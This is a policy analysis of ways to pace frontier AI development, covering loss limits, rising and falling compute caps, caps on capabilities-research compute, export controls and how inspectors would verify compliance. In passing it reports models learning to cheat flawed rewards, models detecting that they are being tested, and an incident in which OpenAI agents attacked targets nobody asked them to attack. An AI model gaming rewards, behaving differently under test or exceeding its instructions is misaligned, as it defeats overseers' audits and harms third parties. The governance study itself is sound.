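Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast frontier capability grows. But he described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

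First, loss does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The figures below come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
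|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

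These figures also give a rough idea of how much such a limit would have held back. Starting from GPT-4o, reinforcement learning added 22 points (to o3) and better pretraining added 10 (to GPT-4.5). If the two gains add up, GPT-4.5 with o3's reinforcement learning would have scored about 159. Under a limit at 0.89, OpenAI could have had the 22 points immediately and the other 10 when the limit ended. The gains may not add up exactly, because the models differed in other ways.

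Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could make its measured loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an article for the AI Futures Project. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a lab was cheating if it changed how it divides text into tokens, or trained a model to predict something other than the next token. Even if every lab were honest, any common limit would have to correct for differences in tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

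The third drawback is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to use smaller pretrained models and train them more heavily afterwards. Improvements in algorithms would make this easy. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a lab can reach the permitted loss with a third of the compute and use the other two thirds for reinforcement learning. A smaller model also takes less compute to run, so the lab can give it more practice attempts and let it reason for longer.

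Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning makes models more likely to depart from what people intend. A model learns to do whatever earns the reward, so an error in the reward can teach it to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not that progress through pretraining would be safer. Pachocki expects that as loss falls, today's main auditing methods will work less well and models will detect more often that they are being tested. A loss limit would therefore slow the risks that come from lower loss and speed up those that come from reinforcement learning, and neither lab has published a comparison of the two.

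### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

OpenAI's history is a partial test of what happens when pretraining stops improving. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from work done after pretraining. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

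A capped lab might not get another burst like that. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 and extended since, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each moved to a faster rate of progress only once, when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The leading labs have all adopted it by now, and they could not do so again under a loss limit.

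In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate the rate of improvement. He measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and about a trillion parameters. He tested them on text from after every model's training data ended and corrected for differences in tokens.

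He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from two things, its pretraining loss and its release date. The effect of the release date shows how much models improved over time at the same loss. The formula fits the data well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores:

- At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0).
- The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, whatever their loss.

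The first figure is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of capped labs, three years under a loss limit would yield roughly 1.6 years of normal progress, with a range of one year to a little over two. Measuring loss on web pages instead of code hardly changed the result. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so these points are not comparable with Kaplan's.

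Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, but says it is far from certain that his result applies to the leading closed labs. None of the labs in his data was under a limit. A capped lab would move staff and chips into post-training, which could raise the rate above 52%. The lab could also run out of easy gains there, particularly if further post-training needs a better pretrained model, and the limit would then slow progress by more than half.

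Distillation is another reason for doubt. Developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which improved partly through pretraining, so some of the 6.9 points may come from other labs' pretraining. If a limit covered every leading lab, none of them could distill from a competitor with better pretraining than its own.

### What a loss limit would store up

A loss limit can store up more pretraining progress than a compute cap of the same length. In the earlier example of a three-year cap on run size, developers were already using their better methods, so only the 27-fold growth in chips remained to be released. Under a loss limit, they could use better methods only to make the permitted model cheaper. When the limit ended, they could apply three years of growth in both chips and methods at once, and effective compute in pretraining could jump 729-fold (27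 × 27).

Larsen and colleagues analyse a much shorter limit, under which labs train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. At the same growth rates, a three-month limit would lead to a jump of only about 1.7-fold when it ended.

Pretraining is also improving unusually fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If OpenAI kept finding improvements at the faster rate but could not use them, after one year under a limit it would have enough unused improvements to lower loss by about twice as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. It might find fewer improvements, because it could not test new methods in models better than the limit allows.

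Larsen and colleagues expect a significant overhang unless developers also limit research on pretraining methods. A lab that broke the agreement could quickly return close to its original path. The unused methods could also reach a developer outside the agreement through spying or a leak. Stein-Perlman made the same point in reply to Davidmanheim, and added that a theft by China would probably end the pacing suddenly. He would rather cap the compute that labs use for AI research.

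Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good, and that the overhang may never be released all at once if developers raise the limit gradually. They also expect the overhang to be somewhat smaller than under a cap on all capabilities, because post-training can continue.

How much the overhang shrinks depends on what the lab does with its pretraining researchers. If they move to reinforcement learning for good, many pretraining methods go undiscovered, so fewer unused methods accumulate. If they stay, or if the lab hires new people for post-training, unused methods accumulate as fast as before. Chips that the lab buys for reinforcement learning or serving customers add to the overhang in either case, because the lab can use them for pretraining later.

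The size of the jump also depends on whether better post-training makes better pretraining more or less valuable. In the example at the start, the lab had 9 points of unused pretraining gains after three years. If reinforcement learning had already taught the model a third of what better pretraining would have, the jump would be 6 points. But reinforcement learning methods also added 21 points under the limit, and if they worked a fifth better on a stronger pretrained model, the jump would be about 13 points.

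Raschka's account makes the second case more likely, at least in part. He says pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it, so a lab that had spent years improving post-training would gain more from better pretraining.

Shifting effort to post-training could create a much larger overhang if it produces AI that does AI research. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. A lab could then move all its human staff out of pretraining without slowing the search for better methods.

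Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. If a limit restricted the use of such advances but not the search for them, they would accumulate until the limit ended, someone stole them or a lab broke the agreement.

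## How to design limits that avoid delayed or regional jumps

Whether a limit on compute leads to a sudden jump depends on what accumulates while it is in force, how it ends, where developers can shift their effort, and who it doesn't cover. Its designers can influence all four, but the designs that let the least capability build up tend to slow AI less or need more countries to take part.

### A cap that rises every year

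A government can reduce the stored capability by raising a cap on a schedule. One suggestion, the "0.2 OOMs/year target", would let the largest permitted training run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so the cap would double every 18 months.

That is slightly faster than Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Such a cap would roughly keep up with AI companies if they spent the same amount on chips every year, but their spending has been rising. If the available chips grow threefold a year, the gap between the largest possible run and the largest permitted one grows about 1.9-fold a year, reaching 6.8-fold after three years. With a fixed cap, the gap would be 27-fold by then. If chips grow only 2.25-fold a year, as AI 2027's forecast projected, the rising cap leaves a gap of about 2.9-fold after three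 years.

The rising cap produces a smaller jump but also a shorter delay. In the earlier example of a three-year cap, where methods also improve threefold a year, a fixed cap leaves developers 18 months behind where they would have been without it, compared with about ten months for the rising cap.

A rising cap can also close the gap without anyone removing the cap. Spending on AI chips cannot outgrow the economy forever, so growth in the supply of chips may eventually slow. If supply grew only 1.3-fold a year while the cap kept rising 1.6-fold, the gap would shrink by almost a fifth each year, and a 6.8-fold gap would disappear within ten years.

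The main difficulty is choosing how fast the cap should grow. Nobody in 2026 knows how fast methods will improve in 2029, and a cap on FLOP does not slow that improvement. AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure the capability of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and adjust its limits accordingly. The suggestion is about limits on how companies divide their compute, but a government could set a cap's growth rate in the same way.

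### A cap that falls as methods improve

A government that wants to keep capability constant has to lower the compute cap as methods improve. The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute they estimate DeepSeek used for V3.

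Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could train existing models further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The agreement needs a separate rule for existing models because many that exceed the ceiling are already public.

Other proposals are far more lenient. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which cap training compute, at levels ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the proposals also limit the speed of computing clusters, one to 10^19 operations per second and the other to 10^20. A cluster at the higher limit would take about four months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at the lower limit would take more than three years. A speed limit therefore gives other countries more time to notice and stop a forbidden run.

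Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years to hold capability constant. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly proposes an international agency that could lower its compute limit to offset better algorithms.

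Lowering the ceiling makes it much harder to enforce. Under MIRI's agreement, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years at full speed to complete one of 10^24. If methods improve threefold a year, a single H100 could do as much after three years as 16 can today. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

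Scher and colleagues would also ban research on more efficient general-purpose AI. A compute cap alone would not stop such research, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that about half of past innovations would have been possible under very strict caps. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden discoveries, citing an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

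The table compares these designs after three years. It assumes that chips and methods each improve threefold a year unless the design prevents it, and that developers use new methods as soon as they find them. Effective compute starts at 1 and would reach 729 without limits.

| Design | Permitted effective compute after three years | Jump if the limit then ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap rising 1.6-fold a year | 107 | 6.8 times |
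| Fixed cap | 27 | 27 times |
| Cap falling threefold a year | 1 | 729 times |
| Fixed cap and no new methods | 1 | 27 times |
| No new chips | 27 | none |
| No new chips and no new methods | 1 | none |

A falling compute cap holds capability constant, but it also builds up a larger overhang than any other design. A research ban, if it works, removes the part of the overhang that comes from better methods. The part that comes from chips would remain under MIRI's agreement, which tracks new chips but lets factories keep making them.

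Scher and colleagues recognise that a country that broke the agreement might use the available chips to build superintelligence before others could intervene. If the coalition destroyed the existing chips and closed the supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement.

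The proposal would keep the restrictions in place until researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work. It also suggests waiting for strong controls on misuse and for a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. Meeting these conditions could take decades. The vetoes prevent either leading country from raising the ceiling alone, but either could still stop complying. A country that did so in year ten would have ten years' worth of additional chips to use.

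The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them and reward whistleblowers. But the transformer's designers trained it on a single machine with eight chips. A secret group could make a comparable discovery with a cluster too small for the coalition to monitor, and a country that later broke the agreement could apply the discovery to all its chips.

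### Limits on making chips

A limit on production leaves no stock of idle chips to release, and it doesn't require closing any factories. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has tripled in the past year, so that two thirds of the chips are new. If factories kept making the same number each year, the stock would only triple over the next three years, instead of growing 27-fold. If methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 81-fold over those three years, compared with 729-fold without the limit.

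Developers would put more effort into better methods, and could also move chips from serving customers to training larger models. A government worried about either would need a second limit. The design also needs cooperation from the few places that make advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot join many treaties, because most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

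A production limit that China doesn't join works much like an export control. Chinese factories could keep expanding while factories elsewhere did not, and the compute gap would narrow every year.

### Leaving in stages

A staged exit spreads the release of an overhang over several years.

Suppose a fixed cap has left a 27-fold gap and chips are still growing threefold a year. To close the gap in three years, the government has to raise the cap ninefold a year, a factor of three for the new chips and another three for the backlog. During that time, AI progress runs at 1.5 times its normal speed. If the government closes the gap over six years instead, the cap rises about 5.2-fold a year and progress runs at 1.25 times its normal speed. If the cap rises only as fast as the supply of chips, progress never exceeds its normal speed, but the gap stays open. A government can therefore choose how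 fast to release the backlog, but using it up speeds up progress for a while unless the growth in chips slows down.

Fixed dates are risky, because they arrive whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three tools and recommends using them in sequence:

- Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development.
- Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue.
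- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time.

Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. A staged exit could avoid this by limiting the size of each increase in the cap and making it conditional on passing a safety check. Being able to stop again would also help. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build in advance an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They intend it for a long halt, but it would also let a government interrupt an exit that was going badly.

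The United States could ease export controls in stages too. Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them, because a buyer keeps the chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access already has a numerical threshold that officials could raise a little each year. Under the regulated-access policy that Rhodium Group describes, American cloud companies would own the chips and could cut off their Chinese customers if relations worsened. That risk would also give Chinese companies a good reason to keep buying from Huawei.

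### Moving compute from research to customers

A government could instead let labs buy as many chips as they like and limit the share they use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out such a plan. A company would log every computing job, with details such as the user, chip type and hours used. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check.

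Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and any work by AI systems that supports these. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. So does a customer's use of a model if the company later trains on it. Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company's compute might change:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
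|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In their announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) "roughly estimate" that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

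This estimate depends on how much the cap slows research and how soon the explosion would otherwise come. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute 4.4-fold. With the exponents from the earlier estimate for a fivefold cut, this would slow research about 1.9-fold if humans did it and about 3-fold if AI systems did. If humans still did the research, the delay would be one year if the explosion would otherwise have come just over a year after the cap began. If AI systems did it, the same delay would fit an explosion otherwise due six months after the cap began. The estimate is therefore plausible for someone who expects an explosion in 2027 or early 2028.

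If the intelligence explosion is further away, growth in compute matters more. If OpenAI's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, research capped at 15% of that compute would return to its original level of compute in less than two years. A cap on research's share causes a one-time reduction, after which research compute can grow as fast as the company's total compute.

If the government dropped the cap, the company could return the chips serving customers to research within days, because they would still be in its data centres. Research compute would jump 4.4-fold. The jump would be the same after three years as after three months, because both the permitted and the forbidden use of chips grow with the company. Under a fixed cap on run size, the jump gets larger every year.

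Customers can make the release smaller. In the example with a 20% share for capabilities research, a company that kept all its customers and returned safety work and misuse checks to their old shares could raise research to 34% of its compute, 1.7 times as much as before. To get back to 66%, or 3.3 times as much, it would have to drop most of its new customers, losing revenue and perhaps breaking contracts. A company that thought it was close to superintelligence might not care. A regulator could slow the release by requiring companies to sell the extra capacity on long contracts.

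AI research can also escape the cap while it is in force. Dean and Larsen list several ways to cheat, and worry most about companies using outside compute and mislabelling capabilities research. Also, if a company under the cap sells twice as much AI work, some buyers will be other AI developers, who can use it for their own research.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a different rule, a deployment lag, under which companies may use only older models for AI research. They rate a compute cap as about as good or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more lasting benefits. A lag also creates an overhang of its own. AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so when the rule ended, a company could immediately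 start using nine months of better models for AI research.

Another economic model, in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), gives reason to doubt that extra compute for safety should come from capability research at all, rather than from customers. The model limits how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. Within those limits, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

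Taking the compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it creates no overhang. Dean and Larsen's plan does the opposite and gives customers far more compute. The proposals differ partly because Gan assumes that safety research can make productive use of much more compute, while Dean and Larsen mainly want more time. Gan's percentages come from a calibrated model and are much less certain than they look.

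### Pacing at home while controlling exports

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI at home while keeping chips from China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

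He believes one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries.

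In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a US law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take precautions. He also supports three chip bills: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

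Export controls complement a domestic slowdown because a country that slows its own labs uses up its lead. Suppose China is six months behind. If American labs work at half speed and Chinese labs at full speed, China catches up in a year. If limited access to chips and to American models they can copy holds Chinese labs to 70% of full speed, catching up takes two and a half years. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control in whether China catches up. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the size of the lead also depends on tighter chip controls and less distillation.

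In the Forethought article *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead in compute matters more than its few months' lead in research. Parrack puts the compute gap at nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

These figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. The American lab could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute. If it used twice as much research compute as the Chinese lab, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have more than 40% of its compute left for safety work and serving customers.

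Parrack also considers how much AI each country could deploy. If China has 1 unit of compute and spends half on research, it has 0.5 left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. The United States could match that research with 0.5 of its 9 units and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. But this counts the matching research only once. If four American labs each matched China's total research compute, the United States would have 7 units left, still 14 times as much as China.

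Pacing might not slow a lab much. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower lab that avoids such setbacks, and has time to protect its models from theft, could keep more of its lead than one that rushes.

Parrack raises the possibility that China pools its compute. If the largest Chinese lab has a quarter of the country's AI compute, a national project would have four times that lab's compute and slightly more than the leading American lab's. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, but that would take time and might face legal obstacles.

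The argument also depends on the compute gap staying wide. If the gap shrank to three to one by 2030, the lowest figure in Rhodium Group's projections, the same calculation would give the United States only five times as much compute for deployment as China. A leading American lab might then have hardly any advantage over a Chinese one. Export controls could help narrow the gap by sending Chinese customers to Huawei. The longer American labs hold back, the longer the controls must remain effective, and the more time China has to build a chip industry that does not need American suppliers.

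In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. One likely reaction is to refuse an agreement that would make the advantage permanent. China might accept limits more readily in exchange for chips, but the United States would then give up the controls that make it practical to slow its own labs. If a deal ended the chip controls and the limits on American labs at once, Chinese labs would receive new chips just as American labs put theirs back into research, and both countries' capabilities would jump at the same time. Easing the chip controls in stages would reduce this danger.

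A limit in one country may not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody elsewhere to catch up. AI Futures Project is more optimistic about domestic limits because they would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse American methods to steal. But the limits would slow only the Chinese progress that depends on American work, and Chinese labs have developed many useful methods themselves.

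Amodei's company, Anthropic, is also currently winning the race it wants to slow, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Competitors could suspect that limits would preserve Anthropic's lead. This does not make the case for slowing down wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the pace.

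### What inspectors would have to establish

Any of these limits fails if developers can do forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so inspectors have to locate the chips before they can check how they are used. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that unmonitored chips would defeat even rules that do not mention compute, such as a ban on using the newest models for research.

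Governments do not yet know where all the chips are, and many restricted ones have already reached China. MIRI's proposed agreement would give countries 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100s into declared facilities, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would each look for undeclared clusters. The inventory would have to include chips made before the agreement, because even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a secret training run.

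Finding out what known chips are being used for is easier when the owner cooperates. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it. Even without deception, if 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of all jobs, it will flag about 10 training runs and 50 other jobs, and inspectors would need to examine all 60.

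A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research requires much more detailed disclosure, because the same chips and similar code can serve safety or capabilities. Dean and Larsen propose having companies describe about 30 of their other projects in each disclosure, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each project uses. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled a fiftieth, the chance would be 45% per report but about 95% over five reports, which would take ten weeks.

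The auditor would still have to recognise what kind of project it was. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the total error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

Chips could do some of the counting. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging and the owner can access them through the chip's software. A more secure proposal would put about 10,000 tiny security circuits in each chip. These circuits would allow a set number of operations before requiring a new licence, and would take up less than 1% of an H100.

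No working version exists, and on the timetable Ansari cites, a government that began now could not rely on such chips before mid-2032. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, much as seals do for nuclear inspectors, because no chip can resist every attack by a determined state. Until then, enforcing limits will depend mainly on inspectors, company records and whistleblowers.

These methods suit some designs better than others. Counting new chips at a few factories is relatively simple. Checking a cap on run size requires access to data centres, and checking a ban on research requires knowing what thousands of people are working on.

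### The designs compared

| Design | What accumulates | How it can end | Where effort can move | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on run size | Chips, in growing numbers | All at once, by repeal, expiry or evasion | Better methods, smaller runs, serving customers | Labs in countries without the cap |
| Cap rising 1.6-fold a year | Chips beyond the yearly increase | With little or no jump if growth in chips slows first | As under a fixed cap | Labs in countries without the cap |
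| Fixed cap with a staged exit | Chips until the exit begins, then a shrinking backlog | Over several years of faster progress | As under a fixed cap | Labs in countries without the cap |
| Falling cap with a research ban (MIRI) | Chips, and any methods found in secret | Gradually if conditions are met, abruptly if the agreement collapses | Secret research on small clusters | Countries that do not join |
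| Limit on chip production | Little, because developers use the chips and methods they have | Slowly, as factories expand | Better methods, and chips taken from customers | Countries with their own chip factories |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Chips serving customers and safety work, worth a 4.4-fold jump in research compute | Within days, or more slowly if customers have contracts | Outside compute, mislabelled projects, customers' own AI research | Foreign labs and companies the rule does not cover |
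| Pacing at home with export controls | Research compute in the United States, and unmet demand for chips in China | Separately, or together in a deal with China | Chinese chips, smuggling, renting abroad | Chinese labs are outside the American limit and short of chips |
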